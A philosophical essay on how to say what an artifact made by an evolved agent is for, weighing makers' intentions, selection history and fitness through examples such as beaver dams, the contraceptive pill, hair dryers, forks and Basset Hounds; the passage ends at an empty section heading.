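# What an Artifact Made by an Evolved Agent Is For: Design Goals, Fitness, and the Purpose of Optimisation

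## The question and the distinctions it needs

Natural selection produced human beings, who make tools, buildings, machines and institutions. Most of these things seem to be *for* something. Teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, is the study of ends, functions and purposes. Tugby notes in *Teleology* that people ascribe functions to chairs and toothbrushes as readily as biologists ascribe them to organs. An artifact made by an evolved agent is a harder case because it results from both the maker's plan and the much longer process of selection that produced a maker capable of planning. Is the artifact for what the maker intended, for the reproductive success it brings, or for whatever it ends up doing, or is its purpose nothing more than the best way of describing it?

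It is easier to say what a screwdriver is for than what a beaver's dam or a contraceptive pill is for. The screwdriver's designer wanted it to turn screws, most buyers use it for that, and its effect on how many children anyone has is negligible.

The dam raises the water around the beaver's lodge. According to *Exploring the dynamics of flow attenuation at a beaver dam sequence*, the extra depth keeps the lodge entrances safely under water, lets beavers reach food without a long walk on land, stops the pond freezing through in winter, and gives them a place to store branches below the surface. All four affect whether a beaver lives to breed. *Wolf Predation Likely Eliminated a Beaver Colony in a Drought‐Stressed Pond* (Diserens, Brzeziński and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when the water runs short. In December 2024, cameras in Białowieża Forest, Poland, filmed a wolf seizing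 an adult beaver a few metres from the edge of a small pond, when the stream above and below it was nearly dry. The pond then had no beavers for at least 18 months. The paper also cites a study of wolf diets in north-east Poland, in which beaver rose from 11% of the biomass eaten in the wettest year to 41% in the driest. One colony is weak evidence, and Diserens and colleagues allow that drought may weaken beavers in some other way, but deep water probably improves a beaver's chances of survival.

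The beaver's own aim is much less clear. Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, watched one young beaver in an experimental pond. It did not respond systematically to changes in the water level, but it went to great lengths to avoid flowing water, and when Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided the sound. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* gives a popular account of work by the researcher Lars Wilsson. His beavers made no attempt to build in still water, but when he played them the sound of running water through a loudspeaker on concrete, they built a dam over the dry floor. If a beaver has an aim at all, it seems closer to stopping the noise than to deepening the pond. The beaver's aim and the effect on its reproduction agree because, in an ordinary stream, whatever quiets the water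 also raises it.

They conflict in the case of the pill. Its designers set out to prevent pregnancy, a woman takes it for that reason, and when it works she has fewer children than she would otherwise have had. Postponing a birth is different from forgoing one, and a smaller family can sometimes leave more descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* mentions a bird whose larger brood all starve on food that would have kept a smaller brood alive. But neither point applies to someone who takes the pill for life and has no children. The pill also reduces the reproduction of its user, not of the chemists who designed it, whereas the beaver is designer, builder and resident in one.

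The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artifact as an object that somebody intentionally makes, by modifying materials, to accomplish some purpose. Spider webs are doubtful cases because web-weaving is instinctive, and beaver dams may or may not qualify. Because this definition includes the maker's intention, using it here would partly settle the question before any argument. A looser definition, on which an artifact is anything an agent makes or arranges, is fairer to all sides. Under it, dams are artifacts whatever goes on in a beaver's head, and so are courts and companies.

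### Four senses of "serves"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, took a screwdriver apart in much this spirit in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. His target is the habit of treating a purpose as though it were somewhere in the metal. A Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a different kind of screw, however firmly its designer meant it to turn screws. Yudkowsky separates four things that the word "purpose" tends to run together:

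- The *cause* of the screwdriver is the designer's mind, which imagined a screw and a turning handle. The actual turning of actual screws comes later, so it cannot be what brought the tool into existence.
- Its *shape* is what is physically there.
- Its *consequence* is what follows from its existence, and this can include a slipped blade and a cut hand.
- Its *meanings* are in the minds of the people who handle it. A murderer buys the screwdriver as a weapon and drops it, and a child picks it up and uses it as a chisel.

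Only the shape is in the screwdriver itself.

He then does the same with a taste bud, which had no designer. Its cause is a long run of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and reproduced. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. Its consequence, in a rich country today, can be that someone eats too much chocolate, gains weight and has fewer children, which is the reverse of the pattern that produced it.

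Put the two cases side by side and "cause" turns out to cover two quite different things, a mind that pictured a result and a track record of earlier copies. A modern screwdriver has both. Somebody once pictured it, and factories go on producing screwdrivers because the earlier ones turned screws and sold. Shape can drop out, since a bare shape is not an end that anything could serve. That leaves four senses in which an artifact might serve an end:

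- *Made for.* The makers had that result in mind. This is the design goal, and the pill's design goal is to prevent pregnancy.
- *Kept or copied because of.* Earlier copies had that effect, and the effect helps to explain why there are later ones. Pharmaceutical companies still make the pill because past pills prevented pregnancies.
- *In fact promotes.* The artifact makes that outcome likelier, whether or not anybody wanted it and whether or not it explains anything. Dams push water sideways over the floodplain, create wetlands and help to recharge the groundwater, as *Beaver*, a review of the animals as ecosystem engineers, describes. Presumably no beaver has ever had a view about groundwater.
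- *Used for.* Somebody now employs it to that end, like the child with the chisel.

Scientists often switch between these senses without saying so. *Activity of beavers as an ecological factor that affects the benthos*, a study of a small Polish river, names safety as the main factor that "motivates" beavers to build and adds that in specific cases the sound of water stimulates them to do it. "Motivates" seems to describe what beavers want, but the case for safety rests largely on what ponds do for beavers, which belongs under the second or third sense. Given the work of Hartman and Wilsson, the sound of water is the better candidate for the first sense.

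Yudkowsky's distinctions are useful even to people who disagree about nearly everything else. He also treats the screwdriver's purpose as a property of the designer's state of mind, which is one of the contested answers, but the distinctions don't depend on that view.

### Selection, fitness and function

Natural selection requires inherited differences, some of which affect how many offspring an organism has. Suppose some beavers dam moving water more readily than others, their young inherit this readiness, and beavers with ponds raise more young. The readiness will then tend to spread, without any beaver having to understand why or anything having to foresee the result.

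Biologists call success of this kind fitness. *Fitness* reports a wide consensus among philosophers of biology that, for individuals, fitness is better treated as a probabilistic disposition, rather like fragility, than as the number of offspring an organism actually leaves. Otherwise "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition. A fragile glass may never break, and a very fit beaver may be killed by a wolf in its first winter. In the simplest version, x is fitter than y in a given environment when the probability that x leaves more offspring than y is above one half. That version needs refining, because variation in the number of offspring matters as well as the average. The philosopher Robert Brandon compares an organism that has two offspring every year with one that has one and three in alternate years. Both average two, but if each generation lasts a year, the first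 line multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 over two years and the second by only 1 × 3 = 3. Philosophers still argue over whether any single formula covers every case, but for arguments about artifacts it is enough to think of fitness as expected success in leaving copies.

Philosophers have assigned fitness to genes, organisms, groups and traits, so a claim about fitness is hard to assess unless it is clear what is being copied. Inclusive fitness, one widely used answer, counts an individual's genetic success through its own offspring and through its effects on the offspring of relatives. A worker bee that never breeds can still do well on this measure by helping her mother raise sisters. An artifact can also have a line of copies. The contraceptive pill's line has flourished by reducing the number of copies that its users' genes leave. "The pill's effect on fitness" could therefore mean a positive effect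 on the pill's own line or a negative one on its users' genes.

The standard example of a function comes from the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound. Why is only the pumping its function? Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, sets out one answer: hearts that pumped blood helped their owners to survive and reproduce, and this explains why there are hearts now, while the sound explains nothing of the sort. Pumping is a selected effect, an effect of earlier members of a line that explains why later members exist. The throbbing is an accidental effect. (A doctor may save a patient by listening to it, but selection did not favour hearts for being audible.)

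An old puzzle behind this is how filtering can explain why a kidney exists, given that the kidney must exist before it can filter anything. Unless the future acts on the past, the explanation must lie in something earlier. Garson describes two candidates: a mind that represented the effect in advance, or earlier things of the same type that had the effect and persisted or reproduced because of it. The first corresponds to *made for* and the second to *kept or copied because of*. A present effect alone cannot explain why a thing exists, and some philosophers conclude that functions were never meant to explain this.

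Functions also set a standard that a thing can fail to meet. A camera malfunctions when it cannot do what its manufacturer made it for, and an inflamed kidney malfunctions when it stops filtering properly. This is one reason not to equate what a thing is for with what it actually does. Tugby gives the example of a knife that is never used to cut anything, but still has the function of cutting and is not defective.

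Three further terms apply to processes that search or sort. An optimiser is a process or agent that reliably moves things towards states ranking high on some criterion, such as a chess program that scores the positions it could reach and plays towards the best score. A selection criterion is the standard by which a selecting process keeps some variants and drops others. When growers take cuttings only from vines with seedless fruit, the criterion is seedlessness, though nobody thinks the vine is trying to be seedless. A proxy is something measurable that an optimiser gets in place of what its makers want. If a programmer wants the chess program to win but scores positions by the pieces left on the board, the piece count is a proxy, and the program may lose the game by taking a queen.

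### Selection, agent, artifact

All of this fits on a short chain in which selection produces an agent and the agent produces an artifact. For example, selection produces a beaver that builds a dam, or a chemist who makes a pill. Each of the three links raises a separate question.

The question about selection is whether it has a target at all. It has a criterion, in the sense that some variants leave more copies than others. But that leaves open whether its products are *for* leaving copies, in any sense that could count as a purpose.

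For the agent, the question is whether it adopts the criterion as its own goal or acquires goals that merely went along with the criterion in the conditions that shaped it, as a liking for sugar once went along with getting enough to eat. Yudkowsky argues that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness. Contraception is obvious evidence in that dispute.

If an artifact has a purpose, that purpose may come from the goal of the agent that made it, the selection that shaped the agent, the artifact's own history of being copied, or its current effects. Some artifacts, such as chess programs, are also optimisers, so we can ask about them what we asked about the beaver.

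People sometimes frame the issue as a choice between an artifact's design goal and "the fitness it happens to produce". Even once we specify whose fitness is meant, that phrase is ambiguous. It can mean the artifact's present effect on somebody's chances of leaving copies, or a past effect that explains why the artifact exists. The word "function" has the same ambiguity in biology. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen, as Garson reports, distinguished a behaviour's survival value from its evolutionary history and used "function" for the survival value, while many philosophers use it for the history. The two can differ. Plants of the genus *Dalechampia* probably first secreted resin as a defence against herbivores, and the resin later became a reward for pollinators, so its present effect doesn't explain its origin.

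The pill now causes a loss to its user's genes, but no selecting process kept the pill in order to cause that loss. Pills continue to be supplied because they prevent pregnancies and people want that. The phrase "happens to produce" describes the genetic loss well enough, but it is a poor description of an effect that explains why an artifact exists, because the artifact does not produce that effect by accident.

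There are four competing views of what an artifact is for. The first is that it is for whatever its makers intended. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, describes this as the typical assumption and rejects it. The second is that its purpose depends on reproductive success, either of the artifact's own line of copies or of its builder's genes. The third is that a system's purpose is what it does, regardless of what anyone planned. The fourth is that there is no deeper fact about purpose, and that talk of purpose is a way of describing and predicting things that can work well or badly.

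## The view that makers' intentions fix what an artifact is for

Most people would say that a corkscrew is for whatever its designer meant it to do, and many philosophers have built theories on that answer. *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the simplest version, on which a thing has the function of doing F if and only if somebody designs, produces or uses it with the intention that it do F. Lynne Baker's view, which Juvshik discusses in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, leaves out users and holds that the intentions of the designer or producer settle what an artifact is for. Juvshik points out that cars are not for making juice, even though you can juice oranges by driving a car over them.

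In *Technical Functions* (2010), the philosophers of technology Houkes and Vermaas offer a much more detailed version of this view. They think common sense is roughly right but leaves the hard questions open. It doesn't settle whether the intentions that count are the engineer's or those of anyone who uses the artifact, or which intentions count, given that an engineer at work wants many things.

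The best argument for the view comes from new artifacts. Artiga's example is the first zipper, which was already for holding together two edges of clothing when its inventor, Gideon Sundback, made it. It can't have got that function from the success of earlier zippers, because there were none. Its actual effects don't settle its function either, since an early prototype may well have jammed and would still have been for fastening clothes. That leaves Sundback's idea of what it should do. Selectionists reply that the zipper inherits its function from his intention, which has a function of its own, but this account still depends on what he intended.

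### Four tests for a theory

Houkes and Vermaas ask four things of any theory of artifact function. All four come from ordinary experience with tools.

- *Proper against accidental function.* A theory should allow an artifact a few lasting proper functions and also some passing, accidental ones. Chairs are for sitting on, though people stand on them to change light bulbs.
- *Malfunction.* An artifact should be able to have a function that it fails to perform.
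- *Physical support.* Anyone who ascribes a function to a thing should need some grounds for thinking that the thing is physically up to it, even if it happens to be broken or the use is a one-off.
- *Innovation.* A theory should give the intuitively right function to a new kind of artifact, such as the first zipper.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009) admit in *Produced to Use* that the choice of tests is somewhat arbitrary, and they mention one critic, Beth Preston, who argues that a theory might do without one of them.

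The simple version easily passes the innovation test, and the jammed prototype shows that it can account for malfunction. It does less well on the other two tests. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, imagine an engineer who designs a sophisticated laser-guided saw, partly to prove her skill and partly to win her company a share of the market. If every result she intends is a function, then one of the saw's functions is to prove that she is good at her job. The simple version also doesn't require physical support, so someone could give a tea bag the function of carrying people to the moon just by sincerely intending it.

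Causal-role theories have trouble explaining malfunction, because they define a part's function as what it contributes to a capacity of the system containing it, and a broken part contributes nothing. A theory that relies only on a history of copying implies that the first zipper had no function. Houkes and Vermaas take something from each of these theories but give intention the main role.

### Use plans and the ICE theory

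Vermaas and Houkes's central idea is that designers mainly produce plans, and produce objects only when a plan requires one that doesn't exist yet. A use plan is a series of actions that can achieve a goal and that includes handling at least one object. In their example, the plan for a hair dryer is to fetch the dryer, plug it in, switch it on, rub your hair while moving the warm air over it, switch the dryer off, unplug it and put it away. The order is partly flexible, since you can unplug the dryer before switching it off, but not before your hair is dry.

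The user, John, believes his hair is wet and wants it dry. He also believes that the plan will dry it, that there is electricity, and that he knows how to handle a dryer. He carries out the plan and feels his hair. If it is still damp, he can carry on, stop caring, or get a towel. He never needs to think about the function of anything, which is one reason Vermaas and Houkes start with goals and actions.

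The designer starts from the user's goal and settles on the nearest version of it that she can realistically help with. She comes to believe that people who follow a certain plan, using an object with a certain physical capacity, will reach that goal. She describes the object and how to make it, checks that the description fits the plan, and tells people the plan. Then she watches what they do. If people using a hair dryer don't end up with dry hair, she can change the plan, redesign the dryer or explain the plan better. Vermaas and Houkes call this a rational reconstruction. Real designers work much less tidily, but these beliefs and decisions would make their work rational.

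On the designer's side, a function is a physical capacity that the artifact is believed to have and that is believed to help the plan reach its goal. Strictly, then, the dryer's function is to blow warm air, and dry hair is the goal of the plan for using it. This definition excludes the ambitious engineer's aim of proving her skill, which is neither a physical capacity of the saw nor the goal of any plan that she gives to users. The saw is not for spreading sawdust either, though it does so very reliably, because no plan for using saws has sawdust as its goal.

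Houkes and Vermaas turn this into a theory they call ICE, after its intentional, causal-role and evolutionist ingredients. Somebody may justifiably ascribe a capacity to an artifact as its function, relative to a particular use plan, when three conditions hold. For the designer of the hair dryer they come out like this:

- *Intentional.* She believes that the dryer can blow warm air, and that the plan leads to dry hair partly because it can.
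- *Causal-role.* She can justify those beliefs, for example by explaining what the fan and the heating element do.
- *Evolutionist.* She has passed the plan on to other people and told them what she believes. A user meets this condition from the receiving end, by getting the plan together with testimony that the designer holds these beliefs.

The last condition is evolutionist only in a weak sense, since it requires a history in which one person passes a plan to another, but no competition between variants. In *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, Houkes (2008) considers the objection that hardly anyone reads manuals and that simple objects such as teapots don't need them. Part of the answer is that people also communicate plans in other ways. Vermaas and Houkes mention demonstrations, advertisements, and physical cues such as buttons, which everyone has learned to push.

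ICE passes one of Houkes and Vermaas's own tests, since it counts blowing warm air but not making noise as the dryer's function, because the communicated plan relies only on the air. It has more trouble with malfunction. If the motor has burnt out and John knows it, he can hardly believe that the dryer is able to blow warm air, yet it is plainly a dryer that has stopped doing its job. Artiga reports that for Houkes and Vermaas, whether the broken dryer keeps its function depends on whether somebody could repair it. He objects that a wrecked phone would then gain or lose its function with advances in repair technology, and that the idea of repair seems to presuppose a function to restore. These are good objections, and the repair condition looks ad hoc.

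Artiga also doubts that physical support should be one of the tests. Amulets are for warding off the evil eye, although they have never done so. The homeopathic preparation Oscillococcinum is made from duck liver and heart, diluted to one part in 10⁴⁰⁰ parts of water. When scientists object that it doesn't work, they assume that it is for treating illness. A defender of ICE can answer that the makers ascribe a healing function to the remedy without being justified in doing so. But that answer concerns what people may reasonably say about the remedy, not what it is for. Artiga notes more generally that ICE is a theory of when people are justified in ascribing functions, which is different from a theory of what it takes to have one.

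The ICE theory handles the zipper well once Sundback has told somebody how to use it. Before that, alone in his workshop, he has communicated nothing. Houkes allows that a designer might communicate a plan to himself by committing it to memory, but calls this a borderline case. The example that most favours the intentional view therefore starts out as a borderline case under the most careful version of that view.

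### Benefits that nobody intended

Sociologists have long been interested in benefits to a group that its members neither intend nor notice, which Robert Merton called latent functions. Artiga's example is a totem pole, which strengthens a tribe's sense of identity even if nobody in the tribe consciously put it up for that reason. If this is one of the pole's functions, an artifact can have a function without anyone intending it.

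An intentionalist can reply that the totem poles' effect on the group is a benefit and not a function, like the sawdust from a saw. But people don't keep making saws because they scatter sawdust, whereas Artiga thinks the effect on the group is part of why people kept making totem poles. The intentionalist therefore has to accept that an effect can explain why an artifact exists without being what the artifact is for. This position is consistent, but it implies that an anthropologist who discovers why a tribe has kept its poles for centuries has learned nothing about what the poles are for, unless someone in the tribe had the same reason in mind.

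Houkes and Vermaas can also decline to address the case, since they initially restrict their theory to technical artifacts and set aside laws, organisations and works of art. This limit is reasonable for a book about engineering, but it helps less with the question of what courts and companies are for, because unnoticed benefits seem most likely to matter in institutions.

### Makers who disagree, and users with other ideas

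Aspirin has had two groups of designers, one with a plan for taking an occasional high dose for pain and the other with a plan for taking a low dose every day to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas accept both plans, so the same tablet is a painkiller under one and a blood thinner under the other. They say something similar about the Rhine, which is industrial cooling water along some stretches and swimming water along others, and is regulated accordingly.

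The requirement of communication also covers designers who fail or change their minds. Spencer Silver tried to develop a strong adhesive and got a very weak one, which another designer later turned into removable sticky notes. Houkes counts both plans but not anyone's private hopes, so the material was a failed glue under the first plan and a success under the second.

This is less useful when the disagreement is inside one team. Houkes admits that his analysis doesn't cover teamwork. Presumably the plan that the team finally communicates is what counts, whatever the individual members wanted. But if they keep the plan vague so that each can read a different purpose into it, the theory doesn't determine whose reading counts. This rarely comes up with screwdrivers, but a committee that founds an institution may well leave its plan vague on purpose.

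A different difficulty for this view is that people use artifacts in ways their makers did not intend. According to Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that designers' intentions are not relevant to the functions of artifacts. His examples include an old-fashioned iron bought as a doorstop and a mainframe computer used as a boat anchor. In an example from Houkes, gardeners discovered without any help from breweries that beer keeps slugs off vegetables.

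Houkes replies that "designer" names a role. Gardeners who work out a plan for using beer and pass it on to other gardeners have designed something, even though they haven't made any beer. Professional designers still have a special standing, which shows in warranties that exclude improper use. Vermaas and Houkes separate this standing from the question of whether a use is rational. Soothing a baby with the drone of a hair dryer is improper but rational, while using one to dry your hair in the shower is neither. A proper use can also be irrational if the designers were wrong about what their plan would achieve.

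The reply works, but it moves the theory from makers to planners. If planning and telling are enough, the gardeners' intentions fix what the beer is for, and the brewer's don't. Houkes and Vermaas recognise that the same reasoning would make Jupiter an artifact, because space agencies use it to speed up probes. To prevent that, they add that somebody must have intentionally produced a thing for it to count as an artifact, while use plans still determine what sort of artifact it is. The maker's intention then helps determine whether the object is an artifact, but its purpose depends on whichever plan applies. If there are several plans, the best available candidate for the one that gives the real purpose is the socially established plan, but social standing isn't an intention.

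### Makers who do not want the standard use

Pruss (2022), in *Artifacts and intentions*, objects to the view that an artifact's defining function comes from its maker's intentions about use. Present-day blacksmiths make swords and halberds that they don't intend anyone to fight with, yet he says these are real weapons, not props. Similarly, somebody might build a nuclear bomb to deter a war and intend it never to explode.

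Pruss tries several repairs. One is that a sword is something made to be physically just like a thing that a smith would make for fighting. But a smith who notices that a fork would be a great backscratcher could forge a backscratcher exactly like a fork, and it would be a backscratcher even though its shape is copied from something for eating with. Another is that the smith need only make the thing so that it *could* serve the purpose. That fails too, because a customer might ask for a fork that is comfortable for scratching her back, and it would still be a fork. The repair Pruss finds most appealing is that a smith makes a fork by intending it to be a fork and succeeding well enough, though he points out that this is circular as a definition of "fork".

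The use-plan account can handle the bomb. A deterrence plan works only because the bomb can explode and the other side knows it. The capacity to explode therefore contributes to the plan's goal even if nobody wants an explosion, and the intentional condition requires nothing more. For the swords, the account can distinguish making from planning. The smith makes the sword, but other people designed the plan for using swords long ago, and people now learn that plan from films.

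Juvshik reports that Simon Evnine distinguishes the function that goes with a kind of artifact from an idiosyncratic function that a particular maker adds. A chocolate bar with a loved one's name on it is for eating, because it is a chocolate bar, and also for reminding its maker of that person. On this view, a smith who makes a sword for display gives it the standard function of swords by intending to make a sword, and also gives it the function of a display piece, which may conflict with the standard one. Evnine's account also reduces the circularity that worried Pruss. The first corkscrew had only the function its inventor gave it, and removing corks became the function of the kind later, once people were producing corkscrews regularly. The drawback is that what a new sword is for depends partly on a history of production, rather than entirely on what its smith has in mind.

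Juvshik isn't persuaded, and takes up an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom in which someone builds a boat and expressly intends that it never go in the water. If you launched it, the builder could fairly protest, "That's not what my boat is for!" Juvshik takes the protest as evidence that this boat isn't for crossing water, although it is certainly a boat. He admits that the protest would carry less weight if the builder had sold you the boat.

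### Whether every artifact has a function

This dispute rests on an assumption that Juvshik calls function essentialism. An essential feature is one that a thing must have to be what it is. The assumption combines two claims, both of which he rejects. The first is that every artifact has some function, and the second is that each kind of artifact has a function that all its members share and nothing else has.

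He offers doodles, sandcastles, some works of art, and a triangle that someone cuts out of cardboard for no further purpose as counterexamples to the claim that every artifact has a function. Bloom's boat is a counterexample to the claim about kinds, and so are chairs and stools, which are both for seating one person. Some philosophers avoid the overlap by making the kinds very narrow, such as the Eames 1957 desk chair. But then "chair" is no longer a kind of artifact, and ordinary kinds like that made the idea attractive in the first place.

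A defender of this view might say that a doodle is for whatever purpose its maker had, such as getting through a dull meeting. Juvshik answers with a story about building a chair to calm down after quarrelling with his boyfriend. The chair is for sitting on. Building it calmed him, but it would be odd to hand him the finished chair the next time he was upset. He also describes a baker who chooses rye over better-selling sourdough because rye was his late wife's favourite. Her preference explains why he baked the loaf but isn't what the loaf is for.

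Juvshik concludes that an artifact is the successful result of someone's intention to make a thing of a certain kind. This involves intending various features, which often but not always include a function. This account considerably weakens the swordsmith case. Pruss starts from the premise that artifacts have defining functions, so a real sword that nobody means for fighting looks like a paradox. Without that premise, the smith has made a real sword by giving it the features he intended, and what it is for is a separate question. The backscratcher is different, because nothing physical distinguishes it from a fork, so the intended function has to distinguish them. Houkes and Vermaas also reject function essentialism, because they hold that functions depend on use plans and so can't be the most basic fact about artifacts.

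### What follows for reproductive success

On this view, an artifact's effect on anyone's reproduction is part of its purpose only if somebody intended it. The contraceptive pill makes its user's genes less likely to be passed on, but this is not part of the pill's purpose because nobody intended that effect. An ovulation test does have a reproductive purpose, because it comes with a plan for use whose goal is to help people conceive.

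A maker can intend an artifact to have an effect without that effect being what the artifact is for. Suppose a chemist works on the pill so that she can afford to bring up four children. Her children are among her reasons for making it, just as market share may be among a manufacturer's reasons for making a saw, but bringing them up is not the goal of any plan she gives to the people who take the pill. Evolution may well have shaped her to want children, but on this view that makes no difference to what the pill is for.

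Whether fitness is part of an artifact's purpose also depends on how we describe what people intend. A couple using an ovulation test want a baby. Very few couples want to increase their expected number of gene copies, even if having the baby does that. If the intention has to be about fitness as such, fitness is part of the purpose of almost no artifact. Even if wanting a child is close enough, fitness is part of the purpose of only a few artifacts, such as ovulation tests and fertility drugs.

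Both readings have trouble with beaver dams. If a beaver is only trying to quiet the stream, it isn't planning a deep pond, let alone a family, and it doesn't give anyone a use plan. Both readings therefore imply that the dam isn't for keeping the water deep enough to protect the lodge. Many biologists would take that as a reason to look for a different theory.

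## The view that selection history fixes what an artifact is for

When a biologist says that beaver dams are for keeping lodge entrances under water, she means that beavers build dams today because the dams of earlier beavers had this effect. She isn't claiming that any beaver planned it. Many philosophers think that tools can get their purposes from the same kind of history.

On this theory, functions are selected effects. Philosophers call it etiological, after the Greek word for cause. *Function and Probability* (Longy, 2006) traces the theory's basic ideas to a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright.

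Ruth Millikan set out a much more detailed version in a 1984 book. She calls the function a thing gets from its history its proper function, which she describes very roughly in *The Language* (2014) as survival value. Her *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives the conditions for copies. A copy has the proper function of doing F if earlier members of its line did F, partly because of features it shares with them through copying, and if it exists because they did F.

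MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, explains that for Millikan one thing is a copy of another in some respect only if changing the original in that respect would have changed the copy to match. A photocopy meets this condition, but two pebbles that happen to look alike don't. For a copied feature to have an effect as its function, the effect must also occur more often with the feature than without it. Suppose some potters make jugs with a pinched lip and others make them without. The jugs with a lip drip less, customers come back for them, and potters copy them. The lip is then for pouring without drips. The potters may have copied the glaze just as faithfully, but if nobody bought a jug for its glaze, the glaze gets no function from this history.

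### Malfunction without a designer

On this theory, a thing's function depends on what its ancestors did, so it malfunctions when it is unable to do the same. Millikan's examples include a can opener that won't open a can and a heart too diseased to pump. Nobody designed the heart, but we can still identify what has gone wrong by comparing it with the hearts whose pumping explains why it exists.

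On this view, a thing can have a function it rarely performs. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still what they are for. Longy reports a similar example from Karen Neander, another leading defender of the theory, in which a pandemic blinds 75% of the population but eyes are still for seeing. The same can be true of artifacts. Eaton cites a survey in which three of every ten paper clips got lost and only one in ten ever held papers together. A theory that identified function with the most common use would have trouble explaining why paper clips are for holding papers.

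Critics of the theory, including Wright in later work, have pointed out that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection. They ask how he could have understood his own discovery if "function" meant "effect favoured by selection". Millikan answers that she isn't trying to report what people mean by the word. She intends her definition to work like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which states what water turned out to be. Neander instead defends the historical account as an analysis of the concept of function.

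Millikan's answer defeats the objection about Harvey, but it makes her theory an empirical claim that could be false. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and she notes that function could likewise have turned out to be several different things. She thinks that organs, words, customs and tools all have their functions for the same underlying reason. This approach also lets her set aside some imaginary cases, such as an exact double of a person that forms by accident and so has no history.

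### Tools that people copy because they work

Nearly every artifact in a modern house is a copy of something. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* gives the screwdriver as an example. People keep making screwdrivers because screwdrivers turn screws, so turning screws is their direct proper function, the function they get from their own line of copies.

According to Eaton, such lines develop as inventors, manufacturers and users keep the tool variants that do something they value. The table fork probably grew out of frustration with knives, which are bad at holding meat still and lifting food out of a boiling pot. Early forks had two widely spaced prongs for carving and serving, and the three- and four-tined versions for eating came later. Once people speared food with forks, table knives no longer needed points and became blunt.

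She acknowledges that the comparison with evolution is imperfect, because forks don't reproduce themselves, have no genes and don't form species. Artiga adds that artifacts often don't compete either. In his example, an umbrella would be for keeping off the rain even if it were the only model anyone had ever made. So for artifacts, "selection history" often means little more than that people kept copying a thing because of what it did.

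Eaton also argues against appealing to makers' intentions, on the grounds that it would take something like magic for a maker's goals to get into an inanimate object. This isn't a very good argument. A birthday present is a present because of what somebody intended, and nobody supposes that the intention is inside the box. The same objection would also apply to selection history, since a fork's history isn't in the metal either.

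Her phonograph example works better. When Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, he intended it for dictation, talking books for the blind, recording the last words of the dying, and several other uses. Playing music was almost an afterthought, and he resisted it when he went into the phonograph business a decade later. But people wanted music, so manufacturers tried cylinders, discs of various materials, and several kinds of drive, and kept those that played music best. Today disc jockeys are among the main buyers of turntables, because records let them manipulate the sound by hand. The design of a 1960s record player is much easier to explain by what people had been buying phonographs for than by Edison's list.

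### Whose copies count

The selection history that matters here is the artifact's own. Eaton measures an artifact's "fitness" by how well it satisfies human needs and desires, not by how many children its makers have. A good fishing net probably helps the family that made it, cigarettes have spread around the world while killing many of the people who smoke them, and paper clips presumably make no difference to anyone's reproduction. The function of each depends on why people kept making it.

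The two kinds of success can be connected. In a coastal village where children learn net-making only from their parents, and where the children of good net-makers are more likely to survive, good nets would become more common partly because their makers left more descendants. Keeping children alive would then help explain why the village has those nets. But this requires the craft to pass from parent to child. If neighbours copy a net because they admire its catch, the design can spread without anyone having more children.

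Beavers don't copy dams from other dams the way potters copy jugs. Millikan faces the same problem with hearts, since your heart isn't a copy of your mother's. Her solution is that genes are copies of earlier genes and build hearts the way those earlier genes did. Similarly, if the readiness to dam moving water spread because ponds protected beavers, then a dam is for keeping the water deep, even if the beaver only wants to stop the noise. The relevant lineage here is that of the builder's own genes. This gives biologists the answer they wanted about dams without implying the same answer for screwdrivers.

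Eaton's intermediate case is what she calls living artifacts, organisms that people have shaped by breeding. Breeders pick the animals with the traits they like from a varied population and let only those mate. Basset Hounds got their long ears this way. The ears helped to trap scent while the dogs tracked small game. Hardly anyone in the United States hunts with Bassets now, but breeders still select for the ears because they look sweet. The ears' function has changed from trapping scent to being cute, though their shape has stayed the same.

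Long ears also reduce airflow and make infection more likely, but they have helped Bassets pass on their genes, because a Basset's chances of breeding depend on what breeders like. This doesn't require the breeders to have more children than anyone else. A trait can therefore be "selected for" even if it harms the animal and does nothing to help its breeders reproduce.

An intentionalist could fairly object that breeders have intentions too, so perhaps the ears are for being cute because that is what breeders want. Longy's distinction between two ways of depending on intentions helps answer this objection. On a selection theory, people's wishes matter when they affect what people buy, use and copy, which historians can study without knowing what anyone was thinking. If a breeder sincerely intends to preserve a good hunting dog but always keeps the puppies that buyers find cutest, the selection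 theory implies that the ears are for being cute, despite the breeder's intention.

### Improvement by accident

Some technologies owe much to luck. Eaton mentions Charles Goodyear, who was trying to make tougher rubber and succeeded when he spilled a mixture on a hot stove. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to make a malaria drug. Frank Epperson made the first popsicle by leaving a fruit drink outside on a freezing night with a stick in it.

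These stories count against the idea that a designer must foresee what a product will do, but they count less against intention in general. In Teflon's case, an accident supplied the variation, but the selection was deliberate, because somebody noticed that the material was useful and decided to make more.

MacIntyre's example of a footpath involves much less deliberate choice. People walk across a field by the easiest route and wear down the grass, which makes the route easier still, so more people take it. Each walker wants only to get across, but together they keep the path open without intending to. It seems natural to say that the path is for crossing the field, though it is an artifact only in the broad sense.

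Millikan's definition for copies doesn't fit the path, which persists without being a copy of another path. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, describes a broader theory from Garson and Papineau in which lasting longer than rivals can also confer a function. If the awkward routes grow over and the convenient one stays open because it is convenient, the surviving path could get its function that way. But the walkers still have their own purposes, and the path lasts only because it suits them.

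### How a new tool can have an evolved function

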